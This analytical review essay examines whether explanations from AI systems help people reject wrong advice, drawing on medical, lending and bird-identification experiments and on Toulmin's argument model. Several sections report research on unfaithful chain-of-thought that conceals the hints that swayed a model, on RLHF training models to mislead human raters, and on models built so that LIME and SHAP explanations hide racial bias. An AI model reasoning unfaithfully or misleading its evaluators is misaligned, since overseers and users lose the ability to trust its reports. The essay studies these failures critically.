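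The same problem affects a finding about the lay group. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time without AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. Xu and colleagues infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That is plausible, but people who are bad at recognising melanomas are wrong more often unaided, which also makes them more likely to meet the definition of deferential.

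In the preprint, people with 10 to 20 years of clinical experience were less deferential than those with one to three years, but people with 5 to 10 years or more than 20 did not differ clearly from the one-to-three-year group. This pattern is less consistent than the one described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia University's DBMI, which says that resistance to bad advice "scaled directly" with clinical experience.

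### Answering before or after seeing the AI

Some participants in each group answered before they saw the AI's answer. The rest saw the AI's output from the start, then reconsidered their answer without it on the screen. The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy, which differed between the two orders by half a point for lay people and 2 points for doctors.

Seeing the AI first seemed to increase the share of deferential participants, which was 8.4 points higher on average among lay people and 19 points higher among doctors who read LLM explanations. Xu and colleagues call this clear evidence for having doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI.

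However, the difference was not statistically significant for either group in the preprint's tests. The experiment split 153 doctors among eight versions, or about 19 per version, so a gap of 19 points is about four doctors. The experiments on cognitive forcing by Buçinca and colleagues are a better reason to ask for an answer first.

### Heatmaps from a deliberately biased AI

If explanations protect doctors from AI errors, they should help most when an AI is wrong for a reason that a doctor can see. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023), which Afroogh and colleagues cite as evidence against explanations.

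The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Everyone saw advice from both an ordinary AI and one that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps could highlight irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as bone.

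Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

| | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Clinicians lost 9.1 points with the heatmaps and slightly more without them, so the heatmaps did not cause the loss. The experiment does not support the claim that explanations made clinicians defer to bad advice.

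The study also gives little support to the safeguard argument. The heatmaps offset 2.3 points of the damage, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or prevented more than half of it. The argument's third premise, that reasons often expose the fault, was true by design. The fourth, that people who see bad grounds will override the advice, mostly did not hold. These clinicians were used to treating patients with respiratory failure, but they weren't specialists in reading X-rays or heatmaps. Someone who doesn't know what a sensible heatmap looks like may not recognise a bad one.

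### A 17.5% rise in trust

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI that explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists already knew. The AI looked for established warning signs in magnified images of moles and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It then named the signs and outlined them on the image, so a doctor could look at each outline and decide whether the sign was there.

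The study had 116 clinicians and three phases. They first worked alone, then with the AI's advice, and finally with its advice and explanations.

| | No AI | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the AI | n/a | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The paper reports that explanations raised trust by 17.5% and doctors' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.34). Doctors agreed with the AI slightly but significantly more often overall. The increase in agreement with wrong advice was not significant, but its interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so it could be substantial.

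Trust also rose by less than the reported 17.5%. The average scores in the paper imply that it went from about 6.7 to 7.0, an increase of 3 or 4%. The 17.5% seems to be the average of the percentage changes for each image, which exaggerates increases. If one score rises from 4 to 8 and another falls from 8 to 4, average trust stays the same, but the changes of +100% and −50% average out at +25%.

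Doctors also trusted the AI slightly more when its reasons overlapped with the ones they had given themselves. This is sensible if both have noticed the right signs, but it also means an explanation can reassure a doctor who has made the same mistake as the AI.

A follow-up, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), found a clearer gain in accuracy. The 76 dermatologists were right 79.9% of the time with advice alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013). The researchers used a somewhat more accurate AI. They also displayed only the explanation it was most confident about, because they suspected the earlier version had shown doctors too much.

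This result is weaker because the dermatologists always saw the explanations second, on images they had already diagnosed, so some of the 2.8 points may come from seeing the images again. Chanda and colleagues reply that doctors remember few of the medical images they see, but the studies they cite were about radiology. Randomly varying the order, or giving a control group a second look without explanations, would have shown whether the second look mattered.

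The follow-up also tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. With explanations on the screen, their gaze settled on an average of 16.7 points when they agreed with the AI and 22.7 when they disagreed. The pattern was similar without explanations. Like the participants who predicted student dropouts, the dermatologists apparently looked more closely when the AI contradicted them.

### What the medical reviews compare

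A 2024 review by Rita Rosenbacke and colleagues covered ten studies of how explanations affect clinicians' trust in AI. Five found that clinicians trusted AI more when it gave explanations, three found no significant effect, and two found that explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. Even a consistent increase in trust would be little evidence of better diagnoses, as the results from Chanda and colleagues show.

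Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) covered 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI systems for medical images (*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*). They read another 90 papers in full but excluded them because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

Heatmaps and other attributions usually seem to improve clinicians' opinions of an AI, but their effects on clinicians' decisions are less clear. In several studies, showing clinicians similar cases or explanations based on medical concepts, like those Chanda and colleagues used, was associated with better opinions of the AI and better decisions.

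That conclusion needs caution because the review did not require studies to compare advice with an explanation against advice alone. It accepted studies that compared one explanation with another, and studies in which clinicians rated explanations without a comparison. Readers therefore can't infer from the number of studies reporting better decisions how often explanations improved on the advice itself. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile, and they treated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias.

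### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

Radiologists gained more from explanations in a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The 101 US radiologists had an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan, typing the answer in their own words. One group had no AI. The other three had output from GPT-4 in one of these formats:

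- a short answer with one diagnosis and few or no reasons
- a list of the five likeliest diagnoses in order, with a brief justification of each
- one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Followed a right diagnosis with sound reasons | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
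| Followed a right diagnosis with faulty reasons | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Followed a wrong diagnosis with faulty reasons | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning improved results by 7.2 points over the short answer (p = 0.040), far more than explanations do on average across fields. Spitzer and colleagues say the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

The last row of the table does not support that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. The two formats differed most when GPT-4 reached the right diagnosis for faulty reasons. Radiologists were more likely to accept those diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning, which improved their accuracy but hardly suggests that they were checking the reasoning. The comparison is rough, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format.

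GPT-4 also gave better advice when it reasoned step by step. It got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15, and one extra case could raise the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to control for this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and reasons were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage (p = 0.016). When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in every format, it had no significant advantage. They note that this second test excludes the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

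The short answer averaged 63 words and sometimes included reasons, so it was not an advice-only condition either. The experiment is better evidence about how to present an LLM's reasoning than about whether to present it.

The list of five diagnoses did surprisingly badly. Doctors routinely draw up such lists to avoid fixing on one diagnosis too early, and Miller's evaluative AI relies on a similar idea. But this list was ranked, so it still recommended an answer, and radiologists followed its first choice 80% of the time when both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth. An unranked list with evidence for and against each diagnosis would test Miller's proposal more fairly.

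### Experience among doctors

Comparing doctors with one another avoids the problem of different tasks, and three of these studies did so.

| Participants | Measure of expertise | Did more expert doctors gain more from explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| 116 clinicians, melanoma (2024) | How much they used and studied dermoscopy | Slightly (correlation 0.20) |
| 76 dermatologists, melanoma (2025) | Years as a dermatologist | No detectable link (correlation −0.08) |
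| 101 radiologists, scans (2026) | Years in radiology, and subspecialty | Similar pattern at all levels |

In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin through a magnifying instrument) gained more from advice with explanations than from advice alone. Clinicians who rarely used dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with advice alone, and the largest drop when the advice came with explanations.

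The two melanoma studies may disagree because they measured different things. An explanation that mentions pseudopods (finger-like projections at the edge of a mole) is useful to someone who can recognise them. A young dermatologist who examines moles every day may recognise them more easily than a senior colleague who mostly treats eczema. If so, familiarity with the signs in an explanation matters more than years in practice. The correlation is weak, though (0.20, interval 0.02 to 0.37).

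A stronger test would give lay people, students, general doctors and specialists the same cases, with and without explanations. It would use cases that each group can sometimes solve alone, and record how often people give the same wrong answer as the AI.

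## What happens when the explanation itself is false

Most of the experiments so far tested whether people noticed when the AI's advice was wrong. The explanation can also be wrong, even when the advice is right. This can happen in four ways, some of which are much easier to catch by reading carefully than others.

| Failure | Example | Could a careful reader detect it from the text alone? |
|---|---|---|
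| The user misreads a sound explanation | A chart shows that loan size matters most across all applicants, and the officer concludes that it decided this application | Yes, by checking what the chart covers |
| The explanation is wrong but the advice is right | The system rightly recommends rejection but cites five missed payments instead of two | Only by knowing the facts of the case |
| The explanation is plausible but isn't what produced the advice | A colleague's note swayed the AI, but its rationale mentions only the size of the loan | Usually not |
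| Someone designed the explanation to deceive | A lender's model uses ethnicity, and the lender publishes an explanation based on income and postcode | Only if it contradicts itself, doesn't support its conclusion or conflicts with something the reader knows |

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how people misread sound explanations. They showed 200 participants predictions of disease risk from one of two simple models whose workings are fully visible, so every explanation was accurate. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them.

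For example, a bar chart showed how important each measurement was to the model overall. One statement was that raising someone's body mass index (BMI) and insulin would raise their predicted risk of diabetes. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart didn't show whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk.

| Explanation | Right about what it showed | Right about what it left open |
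|---|---|---|
| Plot of how two measurements affect the prediction | 85% | about 24% |
| Bar chart of overall importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures come from the paper's regression coefficients. With three of the four explanations, people were right less often than the 33% expected from guessing among the three answers. People most often over-interpreted the two explanations they understood best. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion were more confident than those who recognized that they couldn't draw one.

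Some of these mistakes may have come from general knowledge. Someone who knows that a high BMI is a risk factor for diabetes might answer "true" without having misread the chart. The participants also had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show how much harm such mistakes do. A designer could still easily prevent some of them by stating next to the chart what it leaves out.

### Wrong explanations of right advice

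In *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues give the example of an AI that correctly identified a cerulean warbler but said it had a grey head, which this species doesn't have. A birdwatcher might reject the right answer because of the wrong description, and a beginner might learn something false.

The same team tested such cases in a larger experiment, reported in *Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025). They asked 136 people to name the bird species in 12 photographs, first alone and then with an AI's answer and explanation. Based on a test, they classed 83 of the people as experts and 53 as non-experts. For some people, the explanation was a written description of the bird. For others, it was the three training photographs that the AI treated as most similar. The AI named six of the 12 birds correctly,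 and the explanation matched its answer for three of those six and for three of the six it got wrong.

When the explanation was wrong, non-experts' accuracy fell from 48.8% to 42.9% with descriptions and from 49.3% to 36.7% with photographs. However, the researchers found no effect of the explanation's correctness on accuracy in a regression across all participants.

The overall effect may have been small because explanations that fitted the AI's answer made people more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, experts who saw photographs kept their own right answer 29% of the time if the explanation fitted the AI's answer and 57% of the time if it didn't. A fitting explanation of a wrong answer was three photographs of the wrong species the AI had named, which probably looked convincing. A badly fitting one could even help, because in about 60% of these cases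 the photographs matched the bird the person was trying to identify.

People therefore seem to treat a wrong explanation as a sign of wrong advice. That is sensible if wrong explanations accompany wrong advice more often than right advice. This experiment was designed so that they were equally common with both, which meant a wrong explanation gave no information about whether the advice was right. The experiment also had no advice-only group, so it can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than no explanation.

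*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) summarises two earlier experiments in which people classified birds or architectural styles less accurately when researchers gave them deliberately wrong explanations. In the bird experiment, the harm was greatest for non-experts.

### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Suppose a colleague has written in the loan file that the applicant "looks like a no", and an LLM recommends rejection because of that note. Its rationale instead cites the large loan and the two missed payments. Both facts are true and relevant, so the officer could check them and find no error. But the rationale is false because it implies that these facts led to the recommendation. To discover that, someone would have to remove the note, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changed.

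Researchers test LLMs in much the same way. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues published *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before its answer. In one test, they reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always (A). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose (A) on new questions as a result, but their written reasoning never mentioned the order. When this led them to a wrong answer, they still argued for it in detail.

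Newer reasoning models learn to write much longer chains of thought, but these can still omit what changed the model's answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times.

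| Test | Model | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues (2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young (2026) | DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% |
| Young (2026) | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| Young (2026) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | 89.9% |
| Young (2026) | All 12 models | 69.7% |

The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much these rates depend on the test. Young used more explicit hints, which may have been easier to mention, and the model may have changed between the studies. The rates also depend on the scoring method. Those in the table come from an LLM judge that looked for signs that the answer depended on the hint. A more lenient method, which accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9% with the LLM judge and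 97.3% with the keyword method.

The kind of hint made a bigger difference than model size, and larger models were not reliably more faithful. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as stolen answers but only 35.5% of hints claiming that the model had chosen the same answer before.

Users often read only the final answer, which usually didn't mention the hint. In a rougher keyword count, Young found a mention of it in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, but the questions told them to select exactly one option, so many final answers may have been too short to mention much.

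Planted hints are artificial, but similar failures occur without them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model might answer yes both when asked whether one quantity is larger than another and when asked the reverse, and can give coherent reasoning for both answers. A user who asks only one of the questions has no sign that anything is wrong.

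Careful readers can catch some unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes cases where a model makes a mistake in its written steps, corrects it without writing down the correction, and still reaches the right answer. Anyone who follows the steps will find that they don't lead to the answer.

Reasoning that does lead to the answer is harder to judge. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), seven open models either solved maths problems or were given the right answer and wrote a justification for it. Both kinds of text ended at the same right answer. The researchers could tell them apart better than chance by probing the models, although the signal was weakest in models trained on the output of reasoning models. A loan officer who has only the text cannot use this method.

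No comparable set of rates exists for the strongest current models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI both publish evaluations of faithfulness but measure and report it differently, and that Google DeepMind doesn't report it systematically in its frontier safety reports. The paper suggests an outside test of 18 frontier models by Mayne and colleagues as a possible basis for comparison.

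### Hiding a discriminatory model

An organisation may also want its explanations to mislead. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that used race and gender to predict whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They recruited 47 law students who knew something about bail decisions and asked which information such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court, and objected most to race and gender.

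The researchers then wrote three explanations of the model, each matching its predictions in at least 97% of cases. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of these explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, which used race and gender | 9.1% |
| An explanation that used race, gender, jail and failures to appear | 10% |
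| An explanation that used none of these | 70% |
| An explanation that used jail and failures to appear, but not race or gender | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even when an explanation matches all of a model's predictions, it may not reveal what information the model uses. Suppose that in some city, everyone in certain postcodes belongs to one ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does. An explanation that uses only postcode would agree with a model that uses only ethnicity about every applicant. This strengthens Rudin's objection to explaining black boxes. Rudin worried about cases in which the explanation and the model disagree, but an explanation can also mislead when they always agree.

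Each condition had about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the gap is too large to plausibly be chance. The students judged a whole model rather than individual cases, so the result applies more to auditors and purchasers than to someone following a model's advice. Another six students could query the system about how it treated different groups, and only one of them trusted it.

Feature attributions can be abused in the same way. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed how to build a racially biased model whose LIME and SHAP explanations don't reveal the bias. Both methods work by testing a model on altered versions of real cases. These altered cases tend to look unrealistic, so a model can be built to detect them and give unbiased predictions for them while still discriminating against real people.

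### Deceptive explanations of news headlines

An explanation can also mislead people about the world. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict and could change their rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdicts, and the other also saw a reason for each.

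One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour. The table shows the effect of deceptive feedback on people's ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
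| Additional effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

In both columns, a wrong verdict with an explanation moved people further from the truth than a wrong verdict alone. Because the researchers randomly assigned who saw the explanations, this is good evidence that explanations can make false advice more persuasive. Critics of explainable AI have often lacked this comparison.

The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change beliefs more than honest ones, is less certain. Danry and colleagues measured how far people moved from their first rating. If people already lean towards the truth, an honest explanation has less room to move them than a deceptive one. The researchers also did not plan this comparison in advance.

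Some of the deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the reasons were true. People found these less convincing than valid ones when the headline was false (a difference of 0.35 points), but not when it was true. Careful reading can therefore offer some protection when the headline is false. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were no more resistant to deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading a deceptive explanation.

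GPT-3 wrote the explanations, and the researchers kept the more coherent ones. Current models write much better, so their explanations might deceive more people, but the experiment didn't test this.

The 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also included trivia questions. One of its examples seems to have the labels reversed. It labels "the black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The published paper reports results only for the headlines, not the trivia questions, so this mistake doesn't affect the results above. But it shows how hard it can be to recognise a false explanation from the text, even for people looking for one.

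### Training on human approval

Explanations might become misleading without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use human feedback to train LLMs to give the kinds of answer that people rate highly. If raters can't tell when an answer is wrong, the training may reward answers for sounding right.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained on human feedback, it was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 points on programming problems.

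The result is disputed. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and argued that bugs in the training may explain much of the effect. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they did not find the same result. Rewarding a model for approval gives it an incentive to be convincing, but the original study is weak evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect.

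### Why the safeguard argument needs faithful explanations

People who argue that explanations protect users assume that the reasons given for wrong advice often expose the fault. Reasons that didn't produce the advice may not expose it. In the loan example, the fault was that the AI deferred to a colleague's note. Its explanation instead gave two good reasons for the advice, which gave the officer cause to stop looking.

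Fok and Weld's point that faithfulness matters less than verifiability holds only where the user can verify the answer. When an AI assesses a loan application or predicts whether someone will reoffend, the user has to judge instead whether the AI reached its answer on acceptable grounds. Anyone who wants to know whether a decision was discriminatory has to make the same judgment.

For those decisions, an explanation has to be faithful as well as clear. A clear but unfaithful explanation directs the user's attention to the wrong reasons, and people can misread a faithful one, as Xuan's participants did. Even an explanation that is both faithful and clear may not be enough, as the apartment experiments showed.

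When an explanation is unclear, users can ask questions or learn to read a chart. They can rarely check whether the explanation is faithful to the model, because that means running the model repeatedly on altered inputs or examining its internal workings. Rules that rely on a user or a rejected applicant to catch mistakes therefore also need someone with access to the model to test whether its explanations are true. An applicant who obtains an explanation under the Court of Justice of the EU's ruling, for example, cannot tell a faithful account from a plausible substitute.

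## Whether Toulmin's argument structure makes explanations better

People who cannot verify an AI's answer have to judge whether its reasons support it, so designers need to decide which reasons to show. Many have used a template from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In his 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*, Toulmin objected that formal logic fits very few of the arguments people make in practice, and proposed a six-part model that draws heavily on how lawyers argue. Researchers applied the model to expert systems in the 1990s and now train LLMs to follow it.

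### The six parts

Toulmin's example is about a man called Harry and is set when Bermuda was a British colony. In *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, Verheij (2009) presents most of the parts of Toulmin's argument structure as answers to someone who keeps asking for more support.

- **Claim:** Harry is a British subject.
- **Grounds** (Toulmin's word is "data"): Harry was born in Bermuda.
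- **Warrant:** a person born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. This is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim.
- **Backing:** British nationality law, which shows why the warrant holds.
- **Qualifier:** "presumably", because the warrant has exceptions.
- **Rebuttal:** unless Harry's parents were foreigners, or Harry has become an American citizen.

Two facts can support the same claim in different ways. Harry's birth in Bermuda creates a presumption that he is British. The fact that his parents were not foreigners only removes one reason to doubt that presumption.

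The kind of backing a warrant needs depends on the subject. Toulmin compares the warrants that a whale will be a mammal, a Bermudan will be a Briton and a Saudi Arabian will be a Muslim. They look alike, but the first is based on a system of classification, the second on law and the third on statistics.

Some claims need no argument of this kind because people can check them directly. If Jack's sister Anne is in the room, anyone can see whether she has red hair. If she is elsewhere, but all of Jack's sisters had red hair when last seen, she probably still does, unless she has dyed it or gone grey. Users of Fok and Weld's maze can see whether the route works, but users of medical and lending forecasts have to rely on inference.

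### A sepsis alert in Toulmin's form

Suppose a hospital system warns that a patient is developing sepsis. The patient and all the figures in this example are invented.

| Part | What the alert could show |
|---|---|
| Claim | This patient is developing sepsis |
| Grounds | Temperature 38.7°C, high white cell count, lactate up from 1.4 to 3.1 in four hours, blood pressure falling |
| Warrant | In a patient with signs of infection, rising lactate and falling blood pressure generally mean that the organs are getting too little blood |
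| Backing | The physiology of sepsis, and a study at this hospital in which the system caught 80% of cases |
| Qualifier | About 40% of alerts like this turn out to be sepsis |
| Rebuttal | Unless a recent seizure explains the lactate, bleeding explains the blood pressure, or steroids explain the white cells |

The backing and the qualifier contain very different percentages, and both can be correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and the system sends alerts for 40 of them and for 60 of the other 950. It catches 80% of the sepsis cases, but only 40 of its 100 alerts are correct. A doctor who sees only the 80% could easily mistake it for the chance that this patient has sepsis.

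The rebuttal helps the doctor tell one alert from another. Suppose 20 of the 60 false alarms and 2 of the 40 correct alerts involve patients who have just had a seizure. Then only 2 of the 22 alerts after a seizure are correct (9%), compared with 38 of the other 78 (49%). If the system's data don't include seizures but the nurse saw one, the rebuttal shows why that observation matters to the decision. The 40% figure alone can't show this if it is the same for every alert.

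### Feature attributions have no warrant

A feature attribution for this alert might list lactate at +0.31, blood pressure at +0.22, white cells at +0.12 and age at −0.04. In Toulmin's terms, these are weighted grounds. They show how much each measurement counted, but not why it should count or when it would mislead. The doctor has to supply the warrant, which is easy for lactate but may be impossible for a pattern that nobody has studied.

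Attributions also put every fact in a single list. In Harry's case, "born in Bermuda" and "parents not foreigners" might both get positive weights, although the first creates the presumption and the second only rules out an exception to it.

A written warrant can make a bad pattern easier to challenge. The pneumonia model from the 1990s treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. An attribution might have shown "asthma −0.2", which an attentive doctor could have questioned. The warrant "patients with asthma are generally less likely to die of pneumonia" states the rule the doctor needs to question. Its backing would have been real hospital records, and it would have needed the rebuttal "unless they don't get intensive care".

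Other kinds of explanation supply other parts of Toulmin's structure. A confidence score is a qualifier. A counterfactual resembles a rebuttal, but it describes a change that would alter the system's output, as in "There would be no alert if lactate were 1.8." A rebuttal, such as "unless the patient has had a seizure," describes a situation in which the output may be wrong even though every measurement is correct.

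A neural network contains no written warrant, so a designer or an LLM has to add one afterwards, and that warrant may not match what triggered the alert.

### Gregor and Benbasat's prediction

In *Explanations from intelligent systems* (1999), Gregor and Benbasat reviewed the existing experiments on explanations, most of them on expert systems and similar programs. They thought developers of newer systems, and even of word processor help functions, were ignoring what earlier researchers had learned. They combined three theories to organise the evidence.

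Using a cognitive effort perspective, Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people will not use an explanation that takes too much effort to get. They recommended fitting explanations to the case and showing them automatically, or putting them behind a link if automatic display would be too obtrusive.

Cognitive learning theory concerns how people gain knowledge from explanations. The review found that explanations matter to users when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge they need to help solve the problem. It also concluded that well-designed explanations had improved performance and learning.

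Toulmin's model concerns what an explanation should contain. Gregor and Benbasat predicted that explanations following it would be more persuasive because they would justify the advice adequately. They expected this to increase users' trust, agreement and satisfaction, and to make users more willing to accept the explanation and perhaps the whole system.

The later experiments on student dropouts and mazes support much of what they said about when people use explanations.

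The prediction about Toulmin's model is different because all its outcomes are forms of approval. It assumes that adequate justification makes advice worth accepting. But the sepsis alert in the example is wrong 60% of the time, even with accurate lab values, a sound warrant and a respectable validation study.

### Auditors and students

Ye and Johnson ran the main early experiment, with 20 auditors. They took three kinds of explanation from expert-system research and compared them using a model of argument. The sepsis examples below are invented.

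| Kind of explanation | What it contains | For the sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | The steps the program followed | "Lactate is above 2 and blood pressure is falling, so rule 14 applies" |
| Justification | The rationale behind a step | "Rising lactate matters because it can mean that organs are short of blood" |
| Strategy | The program's overall approach | "The system looks for infection first, then for organ failure" |

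A trace consists mostly of grounds and the rules the program applied to them. A justification adds support for the rules. One rule in MYCIN, for example, recommended two drugs together but included no reason for combining them. Of the three kinds of explanation, justifications changed the auditors' beliefs the most.

Ye and Johnson expected the same result in other fields where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Medicine and lending often fit that description. But if users cannot verify the conclusion, a change in their beliefs doesn't show whether they judged the justification correctly or were simply impressed by it.

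A larger experiment suggests that explanations make a good overall impression. In *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, Everett (1994) had 260 students use a simulated expert system to match products with manufacturing processes. The results confirmed that facts clarified the advice, traces helped students reproduce the reasoning, and justifications led them to endorse it.

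Justifications affected almost everything else the students rated, including how easy the system was to use, even though they did not change how it operated. Perhaps a system is easier to use when its advice makes sense, but a change in so many ratings looks like a halo effect, in which one attractive feature improves people's opinion of the rest. Everett also found that having to press a single key may have discouraged students from viewing an explanation, which fits Gregor and Benbasat's later point about effort.

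### Arguments in online shops

Kim and Benbasat (2006), in *The Effects of Trust-Assuring Arguments on Consumer Trust in Internet Stores*, tested the parts of Toulmin's structure more directly, though they studied online shopping, not AI advice. They asked 112 people from a university to compare two websites selling sports watches, which participants believed were real shops. The first site they visited made no promises about security, privacy or service. The second either made none or displayed 13 arguments in one of three forms.

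In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that nobody can read a customer's details as they travel over the internet. The data are that the shop's software encrypts those details. The backing is that the software is the industry standard and only someone with a secret key can decrypt the details. The warrant, that people cannot read encrypted information, is unstated.

Each version had 28 participants, who rated how trustworthy the second shop was compared with the first, from −7 to +7.

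| What the second shop displayed | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No arguments | 0.28 |
| Claims | 0.81 |
| Claims and data | 1.14 |
| Claims, data and backing | 2.17 |

Claims alone had no significant effect on trust. Adding data made people trust the shop significantly more than a shop with no arguments, and adding backing raised trust further. With all three, trust was almost one standard deviation higher than with no arguments, which is a large effect.

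Participants achieved this without reading much of the backing. On average, those who could see all three parts reported looking at 70% of the claims, 50% of the data and 36% of the backing. A few good reasons may have been enough for them, or knowing that so much support was available may have reassured them.

The full arguments were also longer, and people sometimes treat length as a sign of quality. To test whether length explained the effect, Kim and Benbasat divided participants into those who found the arguments more relevant and those who found them less relevant. People who care little about a subject usually rely more on superficial cues, so any effect of length should have been largest in the second group. The form of the argument made a significant difference only in the first group, and Kim and Benbasat conclude that content was responsible. Their conclusion is reasonable, but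 the evidence for it is not strong, because each group had only about 14 people per version and they did not report a test of whether the effect differed between the two groups.

A more serious limitation is that neither shop deserved more trust than the other. A dishonest shop could copy all 13 arguments, and the experiment doesn't show whether customers would notice. *Trust-Assuring Arguments in B2C E-commerce* (Kim and Benbasat, 2009) reports a second experiment, with 128 people. It varied the content and source of the arguments and the price of the product but, like the first, it measured trust.

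### Acceptance is the wrong outcome

These experiments support Gregor and Benbasat's prediction, but none of them measured whether Toulmin's structure helps people reject wrong advice. A justification that raised acceptance of good and bad advice equally would have looked like a success in all of them.

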